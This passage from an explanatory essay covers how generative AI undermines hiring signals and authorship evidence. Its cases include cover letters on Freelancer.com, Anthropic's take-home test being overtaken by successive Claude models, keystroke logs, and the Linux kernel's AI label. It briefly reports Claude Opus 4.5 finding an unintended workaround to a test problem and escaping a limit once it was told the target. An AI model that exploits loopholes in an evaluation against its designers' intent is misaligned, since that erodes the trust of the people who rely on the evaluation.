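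Two cases show in unusual detail how AI affected those guesses. Economists have studied millions of short cover letters on Freelancer.com, where people hire freelancers for small online jobs. An engineer at the AI company Anthropic has described how the company's own models kept beating the test it used to hire programmers.

### What a well-fitted letter was worth

Applicants on Freelancer.com name a price and write a short letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert examined about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants took about a minute and a half on average to read the job post, write the letter and apply.

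Galdin and Silbert measured how well each letter fitted the job by having an LLM score it from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five asked whether the letter engaged with the particular job, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered grammar, tone, skills and experience. They counted the first five double and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. A letter almost entirely copied from another by the same freelancer got zero on the first five questions. A flawless letter that could have gone to any employer would therefore score about 5, roughly the average before ChatGPT.

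Galdin and Silbert then compared the applicants whom employers hired with the others those employers had probably looked at. This let them express the value of a better letter as the price cut that would have raised the applicant's chance of being hired by the same amount. The table lists that price cut for an improvement of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores are spread. The later figures cover jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

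| One standard deviation better on | Equivalent price cut before ChatGPT | Equivalent price cut in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation on the site | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The $14.85 figure is still more than half the earlier one, although the paper's abstract implies that employers stopped paying for well-fitted letters. The fall looks steeper per point, from about $9 to about $3, because letters varied more in 2024.

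Before ChatGPT, employers seem to have valued only evidence that the applicant had thought about their job. Higher scores on the five job-specific questions made an applicant more attractive, but scores on the other questions, such as grammar and tone, had no clear effect. This may explain the result of an earlier experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, in which software that mostly corrected spelling and grammar helped jobseekers get hired without making employers less satisfied. Correcting an applicant's spelling does not hide whether they read the job post, but an LLM can write a letter that addresses every detail of a post the applicant has barely looked at.

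The letters had also predicted how the work would turn out. Before ChatGPT, each extra point for the letter went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the freelancer would finish the job and get five stars. In 2024 there was no detectable link. The later sample had only 1,659 hires, but that was enough to make it unlikely that a link even half as strong as the old one remained. These figures cover only people who got the job, and an employer who hired someone with a poor letter may have had another good reason to choose them, so the earlier link was probably stronger than measured.

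In 2024, more time spent on an application still predicted a five-star result almost as well as before. But employers cannot see how long an applicant spent, and they could no longer tell from the letter who had been careful. Letters written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, which would have put them near the top before ChatGPT. Among these letters, those that took longer scored slightly lower.

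### Who gets hired when letters say nothing

Galdin and Silbert also built a model to estimate who would lose if letters carried no information. They inferred each applicant's ability from their asking price and effort, assuming, as Spence did, that more able people find effort easier. They fitted the model only to data from before ChatGPT, so that changes in the work itself would not affect the estimate.

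Without informative letters, employers in the model hire applicants from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able applicants tend to have higher costs, so they cannot win jobs by offering the lowest price. Average pay falls by 5%. Employers gain very slightly, because cheaper labour makes up for weaker work, while freelancers as a group lose about 4% of what they gained from the market.

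The 19% and 14% come from a simulation, and nobody has observed such a change on the site. They probably overstate what had happened by 2024, since employers still gave letters some weight. They also depend on the model's surprisingly low estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. In the paper's data on jobs completed before ChatGPT, a one-standard-deviation better reputation went with a roughly 8-point higher chance of a five-star result, compared with about 4 points for a better letter. This may partly be because experienced freelancers are just good at getting five stars. But if reputation is a better guide to ability than the model assumes, employers can make up for more of the loss.

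### The site's own writing tool

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched an AI tool that wrote a cover letter from the job post in one click. It was available to freelancers on plans costing about $9 a month or more, and employers could not tell who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyzes 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. About 65% of eligible freelancers tried the tool, and it produced 17% of all letters after the launch. Freelancers submitted more than three-quarters of these letters within a minute of clicking the button.

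Cui and colleagues measured fit by counting the words a letter shared with the job post, giving rarer words more weight. On this 0-to-1 scale, letters averaged about 0.11 before the launch. In one example, an employer wanted a sideways-scrolling section on a website and wrote that the solution had to work on a demo site. A letter from the tool that restated the request and said the freelancer's method worked on the demo site scored 0.54.

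Using the tool raised a letter's score by 1.3 standard deviations, and freelancers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most from access. After the launch, the link between a letter's score and the applicant's chance of hearing from the employer fell by 52%, and the link between the score and getting the job disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch discounted letters more heavily than newcomers did, probably because they noticed that the applications had changed.

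Freelancers who did not use the tool were hurt too. The link between how well they fit a job and whether employers contacted them fell by 36%. Some of them may have used ChatGPT instead, but an employer who cannot tell which letters a machine wrote has to discount every letter, including those that freelancers wrote themselves.

Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between reputation and being contacted grew by 22%, although Cui and colleagues' September 2025 draft had put the increase at only 5%, so the exact size is uncertain. *Making Talk Cheap* also found that employers valued reputation more. Past work is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have any, and a good letter used to be one of the few ways they could stand out.

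### Where the two studies differ

The studies share a website and reach similar conclusions about letters, but they compare different periods. Cui and colleagues' "before" period starts in January 2023, when some freelancers were already using ChatGPT, and their data end five months after the tool's launch. Galdin and Silbert compare a period entirely before ChatGPT with one more than a year after it. Their scoring also measures whether a letter shows understanding, whereas a count of shared words goes up when a letter repeats the job post.

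The two studies seem to disagree about the overall harm. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work, and pay stayed about the same. Both studies could be right, because the same number of jobs can get done while weaker applicants do more of them. Neither study tested applicants' ability independently, such as with an exam, which would show directly whether this happened.

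Their findings on editing also seem to conflict. Galdin and Silbert found that letters from the AI tool scored lower when freelancers spent more time on them. Cui and colleagues found that applications were more likely to win the job when freelancers spent longer editing the tool's draft. An extra 3.2 minutes was associated with an increase of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of winning, when the average for such letters was only 0.44%. Perhaps editing removed text that merely echoed the job post and added something the employer wanted to know. Freelancers may also have spent longer on jobs that suited them, so the editing may not have caused the success.

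Losing cover letters as a signal does less harm on Freelancer.com because employers there can see reviews of past work. The site also limits how many applications each member can send, though the average coding job still attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29 before. An employer hiring school leavers has neither reviews nor a cap on applications, so the loss might do much more harm.

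### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic's performance engineers make programs run faster on the specialised chips that train AI models. In late 2023, the company needed to hire more of them than its interviewers had time to assess. Tristan Hume, a lead on the team, spent two weeks designing a test that candidates could take at home. His *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) describes what happened to the test.

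Anthropic gave candidates a simulation of an imaginary chip and a slow program to run on it. They first had to fix a bug in the program. The program did one thing at a time, but the chip could do several at once, so candidates had to rewrite the program to use this ability. Their score was the number of clock cycles, the chip's basic time steps, that the program took to finish. They had four hours and could use AI, although Anthropic's general guidance asks candidates not to use it on take-home tests unless told otherwise.

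More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Hume says the test predicted performance well. One early candidate scored far above the rest and, soon after joining, found a way around a bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university and would have been hard to hire confidently on their CVs alone. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Anthropic does not know how well the people it rejected would have done.

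By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The next model, Claude Opus 4, beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the test from that point. The new version gave the chip more features, dropped a part Claude had already solved, and cut the time to two hours, mainly because four-hour slots were hard to schedule.

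The second version of the test lasted several months. Then Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour and stopped, having concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory could not go any faster. Hume told the model how few cycles the task could take, and it found a way around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best score any candidate had achieved in that time, and that candidate had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

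Hume's first attempt at a third version of the take-home test used a hard problem from real work at Anthropic, about rearranging data on a chip. Opus 4.5 found a workaround that Hume had not considered. Hume changed the problem to prevent the workaround, and the model then solved the intended problem when given longer to think. Engineers have struggled with this kind of problem on many platforms, so the model had probably learned from many similar examples.

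Anthropic's replacement test is a set of deliberately unusual puzzles, inspired by Zachtronics programming games, that candidates must solve with a tiny instruction set and as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it, while colleagues with less practice than he had could still beat the model. Candidates get no debugging tools, so they have to decide whether to build some, perhaps with AI. Early scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work, but the puzzles resemble the job much less than the original test did.

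### Measuring what the person adds

Peh and colleagues' point about exams also applies to take-home tests that permit AI. Such a test reveals a candidate's skill only if the candidate can do better than the AI alone. Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles (fewer is better) in an ordinary session on the second version of the test. Three candidates who would have reached 5,000, 2,500 and 1,790 cycles unaided could all submit 1,790 by giving Opus 4.5 the task, so the employer could not tell them apart.

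Some of Hume's colleagues suggested passing only candidates who clearly beat the AI, but Hume thought Claude's speed would be a problem. People typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the task, while Claude was already improving its solution. A candidate who tried to steer Claude would always be catching up, and might do best by just watching. A longer test would help, because people still had an advantage over Claude on long tasks, but few candidates can spare a week.

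A person's contribution can also be very small and still matter. In Hume's session with Opus 4.5, the decisive help was a single number, the cycle count that showed a better solution existed. Recognizing that an answer can be improved is a useful skill for someone who supervises AI. But a candidate could get the number from a friend who had taken the test, and the finished program would look the same.

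The AI's own score is also a moving target. Anthropic published the original task, and the investment firm Paradigm now hosts a public leaderboard for it. The table combines Hume's figures with some from Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*:

| Model and conditions | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | 1,790 |
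| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours with extra computing | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with extra computing | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one 3-hour run | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved set-up | 1,363 |
| Claude Fable 5, one 4-hour run | 999 |

In January 2026, Anthropic invited anyone who could get below 1,487 cycles to send in their code and a résumé. Fable 5 later did so easily in a single run, so a score just under that threshold is now weak evidence of an applicant's ability. Paradigm warns that its figures come from single runs and may differ if the runs are repeated. The figures also cover only the retired task, and Fable 5 may do less well on the strange puzzles. But two earlier versions of the test each lost their value when a new model arrived, and there is no obvious reason why the third should stay useful for long.

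Other managers at Anthropic have given up on such tests. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) announced in October that the author's teams would no longer give candidates coding interviews, which had been "a weak but useful predictor" of success. Rieseberg argues that a small programming challenge is now as pointless as a quiz on assembly, a low-level language few programmers still write by hand, because Claude is better at both. The most effective people on these teams succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests.

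That last observation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Until October, candidates had to pass coding interviews to join, so Rieseberg has mostly seen people who were at least fairly good at them. Differences among those people may hardly matter, but they could still differ greatly from the people who failed.

### Bans and the search for cheats

An employer can instead tell candidates not to use AI. Hume rejected a ban partly because Anthropic could not enforce it on people working at home, and partly because its engineers use AI every day. A ban makes more sense when the employer wants to know what candidates can do unaided, but the employer then needs a way to catch those who ignore it.

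Many employers believe that candidates use AI even when told not to. Tech Times UK's *It's Like an Autocue* (2026) reports a survey by the Institute of Student Employers in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct in recruitment, including unauthorised AI use. The figure combines suspicion with proof and would include a large employer with one doubtful case among thousands of applicants, so it does not show how many candidates cheat.

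The same article quotes a Manchester recruiter who listens for delays, filler phrases and unnatural language as signs that a candidate is reading answers from a screen. These signs are poor grounds for rejecting anyone. Nervous people pause and use filler phrases, and so do people who stammer or are working in a second language. A deaf candidate who relies on captions or an interpreter will also answer after a delay.

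Recruiters know they make such mistakes. Cawley (2026), in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted to rejecting real candidates they had mistaken for AI. The figure counts recruiters who did this at least once, so it doesn't show how often they make the mistake. A candidate wrongly rejected this way rarely learns the reason and, unlike the accused writers at the Caine Prize, has no chance to show a draft or explain.

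### Interviews in person

Supervision avoids most of this guesswork. If the interviewer can see that a candidate isn't using AI, the question doesn't need to be too hard for AI. It is difficult to find questions that are short enough for an interview and too hard for current models. Hume wrote an interview question in 2023 to resist AI, and by the following year two Claude models had beaten both halves of it. Anthropic still uses the question because its other interview questions are no more resistant.

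The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that 63 engineers who conduct interviews on a practice platform had noticed harder questions, more worry about cheating and more interviews that allow AI. Asking harder questions is probably a poor response to cheating if used alone, because it makes interviews harder for honest candidates but may not affect someone secretly using AI.

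An interviewer on a video call may not see a candidate's second screen or earpiece. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company was introducing at least one in-person round to check that candidates had mastered the fundamentals. Meeting in person also makes it much harder for someone to impersonate a candidate.

The disadvantage of an interview without AI is that it tests a way of working that the job may no longer involve. Unaided skill may still matter if it helps people notice when AI is wrong. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee, so human attention had become the bottleneck. Hiring managers there increasingly look for autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. An interviewer could test judgment without AI by giving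 the candidate flawed AI-written code and asking what is wrong with it.

### Interviews that supply the AI

Some employers now provide the AI themselves. In June 2025, the design software company Canva said it expected candidates for many engineering jobs to use AI in technical interviews, and Meta began testing coding interviews with an AI assistant that year. If everyone gets the same assistant, candidates who pay for a better model lose their advantage, and honest candidates no longer compete with people who use AI secretly.

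The interviewer can also watch the candidate work. Two candidates may finish with the same program even though one accepted everything the AI proposed and the other rejected a bad design and asked for a missing test. The second candidate's judgment is close to what Anthropic's managers say they want, but the finished program doesn't show it. An employer that wanted the same information without a live interviewer would need a record of the session.

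Hume's experience suggests giving the task to the AI alone before giving it to any candidate. If the AI succeeds, the interviewer learns almost nothing about a candidate from the finished program and has to judge the conversation instead. That is more subjective than counting clock cycles. Interviewers may prefer candidates who use AI the way they do, unless they decide beforehand what counts as good judgment and score everyone on it.

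### Asking candidates to explain their work

An employer can keep the take-home test and ask candidates about their submission afterwards, much as Peh and colleagues propose for exams. The interviewer might point to one function and ask why it is there, what would break without it, or how it should change if the data were ten times larger. Candidates who understand the program can usually answer, whether or not AI wrote it, while those who only pasted it in may struggle unless they have AI help during the interview.

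The best questions ask for something new, such as a change to the program. A candidate can have an LLM explain the program the night before and memorise the explanation, but it is harder to prepare for every possible change. This check tests whether a candidate understands the solution, but not whether they could have found it. Understanding may matter more in a job that consists largely of supervising AI.

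The main drawback of asking candidates to explain their work orally is the time it takes interviewers. Half an hour with each of Anthropic's 1,000 candidates would have taken 500 hours, and the company created the test because its engineers could not interview everyone. It could question only those who passed, but that would save little time if AI lets nearly everyone pass. Oral explanation therefore works best after a test that still eliminates many people.

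Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) describes a survey by Greenhouse, a hiring software company, of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. More than half said they had added a human interview, which slows hiring down. About two-fifths said interviews conducted by AI had helped them find strong candidates they might otherwise have missed. AI may therefore save enough time to offset some of the delay it causes, though Greenhouse has a commercial interest in that finding.

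### Paid trials and open contests

A paid trial, in which the candidate does real work for the employer for a few days or weeks, is the most realistic of the alternatives. The candidate can use the usual tools, ask colleagues questions and deal with the consequences of an early mistake. A longer task also leaves more room for work where people still add something to AI. Hume's examples of such work are tough debugging, designing systems and checking that they are correct, which he notes are hard to test objectively without a lot of time.

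A small job on Freelancer.com is in effect a paid trial. The employer risks perhaps $100, and later employers can learn more from the resulting review than they now can from a cover letter. A trial costs more for a company filling a permanent job, because somebody has to prepare the work and supervise the candidate. Trials also favour people who are free to take them, since someone with a full-time job may have to use up holiday and someone on a work visa may not be allowed to accept the pay.

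Open contests are cheaper for the employer. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a machine-learning contest that the company ran partly to find talent. Entrants widely used AI agents, which let more people take part but made it harder to review and score entries and to decide who deserved credit. OpenAI reran every record-setting entry to confirm its result. It concluded that such contests can reveal unusual taste and persistence, and persistence at least is hard to hand over to an AI. But entrants work unpaid, so contests also favor people with spare time.

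### Which methods predict good work?

A 2022 review led by Paul Sackett estimated how strongly the results of different hiring methods correlate with later job performance, where 0 means a method is useless and 1 means it is perfect. The correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and is scored by the same standard. It was 0.33 for tests that sample the actual work and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. So an extra informal interview, which some employers may be adding, is unlikely to replace a good test.

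These estimates come from candidates who did not have LLMs. The figure for structured interviews probably still holds if the interviews are supervised and the job has not changed too much. The figure for work samples probably does not hold for an unsupervised test that AI can pass. There is little evidence either way for interviews in which candidates are given AI. Hume's comparison of puzzle scores with past work is a start, but that work mostly predates the AI tools these candidates will use on the job.

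An employer could test whether a new format predicts job performance by recording the scores without using them to decide whom to hire, then comparing them with performance a year later. That would avoid the problem with Rieseberg's observation, because people with low scores would get jobs too. But a new model could make the test obsolete within that year, so the results might come too late to be useful.

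### Who pays for the stricter methods

In-person interviews cost most for candidates who live far away. Someone who needs a flight may lose two days' pay as well as the fare, and may have to make such trips for several employers. Employers can pay for travel, but this gives them a reason to invite fewer distant candidates. On Freelancer.com, where the largest group of applicants is in India and the largest group of employers in the United States, meeting in person is not feasible. Test centres near candidates' homes would reduce the cost, as they do for accountancy exams, though only large employers or groups of employers could easily arrange them.

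A take-home test spares disabled candidates travel, which can be painful or impossible for some, and lets them rest, use their own equipment and work without somebody watching. A strict ban on AI may rule out dictation, captioning or reading software that a candidate depends on, since many of these tools now use AI. Employers in the US and the UK are legally required to make reasonable adjustments, but candidates often have to disclose a disability to get one, and some will fear that doing so counts against them.

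Employers can avoid some of this harm by saying in advance which tools are allowed, exempting assistive software from any ban, and offering a supervised video interview to people who cannot travel. Cheating is slightly easier in a video interview than in an in-person one, but for most jobs that risk seems acceptable, particularly if the employer asks candidates to explain and change their own work during the call.

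Newcomers may lose the most. Anthropic's original test helped it hire people straight from university, and a thoughtful letter helped freelancers without reviews. When such tests and letters stop working, employers tend to rely more on reputation and experience. Rieseberg is optimistic, having seen relatively new engineers overtake more experienced colleagues with AI's help. But Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring, so fewer newcomers will get the chance to do the same.

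## Keeping a record of the work: keystroke logs, version histories and AI transcripts

A process log can later show a judge some of what a live interviewer would have seen. Software records the log while the person writes or programs, so an honest person does little extra work. Some university teachers now require logs for essays, and some programmers want contributors to attach their AI conversations to the code they submit. The Linux project tried a much lighter rule, a one-line label on AI-assisted code, and abandoned it in October 2026.

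### What a writing log records

The simplest log is the version history that Google Docs keeps automatically, which shows how a document grew and who changed it. A keystroke log records every key press and its exact time, so software can work out where the writer paused, for how long, and what they deleted.

Other tools record where the text came from. Grammarly Authorship, which writers switch on in Google Docs or Microsoft Word, separates typed text from text pasted from a web page or an unknown source, according to Chapman University's *Grammarly Authorship Is Now Available to the Chapman Community* (2024). The tool's report also gives the time spent and the number of sessions. One entry in a sample report from Grammarly labels a passage as AI-generated and lists ChatGPT as the source, with 51 words added and none changed.

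In *Reviewing students' version histories for AI*, Reagle describes requiring students to share an editable document, with its history, from the moment they start. Students who use AI must add a note that includes their important prompts. Between 10% and 20% of students forgot to send the link, and Reagle gave them a zero until they did. Reagle found the policy a hassle but believed it had reduced misconduct, though there was no class without the policy to compare against.

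### Telling composing from copying

A teacher reading a log looks mainly at pauses and revisions. In this invented example, two students each submit a 190-word paragraph:

| Time | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 minutes | Types 40 words, with long pauses before most sentences | Types 115 words at a steady pace |
| 3–5 minutes | Types 50 more words | Types 75 more words and corrects six misspellings |
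| 5–9 minutes | Deletes 35 words and types 50 that make a different claim | Has finished |
| 9–16 minutes | Pastes a 20-word quotation from an article, types 65 words and moves the first sentence to the end | |

Student A's log looks like composing. A typed 205 words and kept 170, paused where a writer has to decide what to say next, and made one revision that changed the argument. Student B's log looks more like copying, because B typed 190 words, kept them all and corrected only spelling. If B had pasted the words all at once, the teacher would have even more reason to ask where they came from.

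But B may have written the paragraph on paper first, or in another document. The teacher should ask to see any earlier draft, or ask B to explain the argument, before accusing anyone.

### How accurate the readings are

In *Using Keystroke Dynamics to Detect Nonoriginal Text*, Deane, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether software can use keystroke records to distinguish copied text from original writing. They report more than 94% accuracy in a laboratory study where people either copied a known text or wrote their own, and more than 89% on data from real exams. The researchers could not be sure which exam essays were copied, so they relied on indirect evidence such as similarity to other submissions.

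Even 89% accuracy is too low for deciding misconduct cases. If 10 of 100 essays are copied, and the software correctly classifies 89% of both copied and honest essays, it will flag about nine copied essays and ten honest ones. More than half the accusations would then be false.

The software can also be less accurate in conditions it was not trained on. *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) describes a system trained to distinguish unaided from AI-assisted writing by its pauses, rhythm and edits. The system was right 75% to 86% of the time when the test conditions matched those in training and 52% to 81% of the time when they did not, compared with 50% for random guessing.

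Logs can be staged. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) argues that timing records can show that somebody typed a text but not where its words came from. A log that includes the text and its revisions gives a judge more evidence than timing alone, but it is still much better at exposing careless cheating than at proving honesty. An entry showing a long passage pasted from ChatGPT is strong evidence of AI use, whereas a natural-looking history is only moderate evidence that the student did the thinking.

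That moderate evidence may still be useful, because a dishonest student has to spend time faking a convincing log, while an honest student produces one just by doing the assignment. Logs will lose this value if faking one becomes as easy as generating an essay.

### Making a log hard to alter

A student accused in June could edit a log from March. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable, using the hashes and signatures that also protect camera files. In this example, the hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones:

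1. The software saves the first entry, which includes the words typed and the time, and calculates its hash, a41c.
2. It puts a41c into the second entry and hashes that whole entry, which gives 7be9.
3. It puts 7be9 into the third entry, whose hash is d203.
4. At the end of the session, it sends d203 to an outside timestamping service. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it, without ever seeing the essay.
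5. Anyone checking the log later recalculates all the hashes and compares the last one with the one the service signed.

If the student changes the first entry, its hash will no longer match the a41c recorded in the second. The student could recalculate every later hash to repair the chain, but the last one would then differ from d203. Without the outside party's signed timestamp, anybody who held the log could rewrite it from the beginning and produce a chain whose hashes all matched.

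If a log passes the check, its entries existed in their current order by the time on the timestamp, and nobody has changed them since. The times inside the entries are less certain because they come from the student's own computer. A teacher can limit this problem by giving out a random number at the start and requiring it in the first entry. Each later entry depends on the one before, and nobody could have known the number earlier, so the student cannot have built the log before the teacher gave it out.

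None of this shows that the log was accurate when the software made it, that the ideas were the typist's own, or that the student kept only one log. Someone could copy text from a second device and still produce a perfect chain. Tamper-evidence is most useful when the dispute is about whether somebody invented or edited the record after an accusation, which was a reasonable worry about the drafts in the fiction prize cases.

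### Privacy and people who work differently

Keystroke logs collect much more than a teacher needs. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) points out that typing patterns can reveal fatigue and neurological conditions, and that variation in the time between key presses is linked to the progression of early Parkinson's disease. Students who agree to prove they wrote an essay have not agreed to reveal information about their health. Grammarly says its Authorship tool does not track web browsing unrelated to text pasted into the document, but a university would have to trust the company or check the claim.

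As a remedy, the paper proposes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A student's software could prove that a writing session met certain conditions for human writing while keeping the exact timings and unfinished drafts private. According to the paper, this would establish that a human composed the text, but not which human. Even that claim seems too strong, since the person could be copying somebody else's words. The method would also hide the drafts, the part of the log a teacher can most usefully discuss with a student.

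A simpler way to protect privacy is to collect less. In *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta*, Mills asks students for the summary report but tells them to leave out the replay, which shows the document being written. Mills thought the replay unnecessary and worried that it would make some students self-conscious about rough drafts. People often work out what they think by writing a bad first draft, and a student who expects a teacher to watch every sentence appear may avoid trying an idea that could look foolish.

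Logs also favour people who compose at a keyboard in the way the teacher expects. Someone who dictates because typing hurts may produce long blocks of text with few corrections. A student who plans everything in their head, or drafts in another language and then translates, may have a log much like B's. In *Using Keystroke Behavior Patterns to Detect Nonauthentic Texts in Writing Assessments*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that their software wrongly flagged men's original essays slightly more often than women's, a negligible difference. That result is reassuring about gender but provides little evidence about disabled writers.

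A missing log is weak evidence of misconduct too. St. John's University warns that Authorship works as expected only if users follow its instructions exactly, and that their browsers must accept third-party cookies, which many people block for privacy. A rule that treats a missing log as an admission would punish students for technical failures and for forgetting to include a link.

### Logs as protection for the accused

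Many defenders of logs see them mainly as a way to help honest students. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, argues that universities could once trace a copied paragraph to its source and produce that source at a hearing, whereas an AI detector gives only a number with no explanation. Goldbach cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The best current detectors make far fewer such errors, but the argument about hearings still holds, because students can answer questions about a draft in a way they can't with an unexplained number.

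In *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, Gortmaker (2026) argues that teachers can check for AI without policing students. Gortmaker has kept assigning take-home essays in small seminars and a 70-student lecture, using Process Feedback, a free browser extension that shows how a Google Docs document developed. The displays also help Gortmaker and the students discuss how they write. In-class essays prevent most cheating, but they leave less time for revision and take up hours that a seminar needs for discussion.

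Reading the logs would also take time. At five minutes per log, 70 essays would add almost six hours to a teacher's work. A teacher who read a log only when something else in the essay raised a question would need much less time, but every student would still have to keep one.

Grammarly says millions of students have opted in to Authorship, which it presents as protection against false accusations. If using it is optional, students can decide whether that protection is worth the loss of privacy. But if most honest students submit logs, a teacher may start to wonder about those who don't, and students with good reasons for refusing will feel pressure to submit them too.

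### Why Linux dropped its AI label

Software projects have an advantage over teachers because they can test the work itself and mostly want to know whether it is sound. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, decide whether to accept changes that contributors propose. In early 2026, the project began asking contributors to name the AI tool and model in an "Assisted-by" line on any change made with AI help.

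Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, warned on its mailing list in January that people sending careless AI-generated code would not label it, and that "the documentation is for good actors". In July, Christian Brauner shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", because model names gave software companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. Jeff Layton proposed removing the label, since many people ignored it and nobody had explained what the information was for.

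By October, only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the next version (about 10%) carried the label, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that about 90% of contributors used LLMs. Some contributors had not read the rule, and others feared a backlash. Another developer pointed out on the mailing list that maintainers could not enforce the rule, because a contributor could deny using AI and nobody could prove otherwise.

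Maintainers could learn little from the absence of a label. Suppose 90% of patches had AI help and 10% carried the label, all of them honestly. Of every 100 patches, 90 would have no label, and 80 of those would be AI-assisted. Seeing no label should then lower a maintainer's estimate of the chance of AI help only from 90% to 89%. Even if half of all patches had AI help, the estimate would fall only from 50% to 44%.

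About 30 senior developers agreed to drop the requirement at a meeting in Prague on 8 October. Laurent Pinchart argued that the project still needed to state clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied sarcastically that contributors should stop using compilers, and said that what mattered was whether they understood their code (Linuxiac, *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, 2026). The comparison is imperfect, because a compiler turns the programmer's own decisions into machine instructions, while an LLM can make a design decision that the programmer never notices, though a label would not show whether the programmer had noticed it.

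Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, and people at the meeting suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. In the July discussion, one maintainer said this information helped in deciding how and how soon to review a patch. Another participant proposed a label that said what the AI had done, such as generating test cases. Like the computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed, these developers cared more about what the model had done than about which model it was.

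The kernel's remaining rules focus on responsibility and on evidence a maintainer can check. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires a person to review all AI-generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it. When an AI assistant reports a significant bug, it must try to supply a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and state if it could not produce or test one. A maintainer can run a reproducer without trusting the contributor's account. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the project also uses several AI models to review patches.

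Critics think the kernel project has given up information it will later need. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) argues that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused a serious defect. It also argues that unlabelled AI code could make the kernel's open-source licence unenforceable in the US, where AI output has no copyright. The legal conclusion is speculative, as the courts have not settled how copyright applies to code that people and AI write together. The point about defects is stronger, but most contributors left the label out, so it could not have supported a fair comparison between AI-assisted code and other code.

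### Attaching the AI conversation

Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, accepts AI-generated code only if contributors disclose it and a person has taken part in the work. Continue's *We're Losing Open Contribution* quotes Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, as wanting to trace every changed line back to a complete public history that includes the prompts, because "the session exposes true expertise or slop". According to a post quoted on Hacker News, he ultimately wants full transcripts but thinks too few tools support them.

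txaio, a library for the programming language Python, has already published some of this material. The documentation listed under txaio's *AI Policy* includes a disclosure process, an audit log of AI-assisted work and an archived conversation with the AI assistant Copilot. In that conversation, the user asked how to make the exchange public and verifiable, and how to protect it from tampering.

A transcript records the prompts and replies, and often the files an AI agent read, the commands it ran and the tests that failed. If two contributors submit the same code, a maintainer who reads their transcripts can tell whether one accepted the AI's first answer while the other spotted a flaw in it. An interviewer can see the same difference by watching candidates use AI.

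Transcripts share the main weakness of keystroke logs, since a contributor may have done the important thinking in a different conversation. They can also expose credentials such as passwords, and a programmer on Hacker News who was building a tool to attach transcripts noted the need to remove them. Contributors therefore have a legitimate reason to edit the record, and a reader cannot easily tell whether the missing text was a password or an embarrassing prompt. A tamper-evident log could at least show where someone removed an entry, if it kept that entry's hash.

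Reading transcripts would be much more work than reading labels. If maintainers spent ten minutes on a transcript for each of those 18,533 kernel changes, they would need about 3,100 hours for a single kernel version. They could request transcripts only for patches that were risky or that the contributor could not explain, but contributors would still have to save every conversation in case a maintainer asked for it.

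## The Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over where its ideas came from

Mathematicians, like software maintainers, can have reason to ask for someone's AI records. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two mathematicians working on closely related problems had been putting their unpublished drafts into an OpenAI product, and one of them asked whether those drafts had contributed to the solution.

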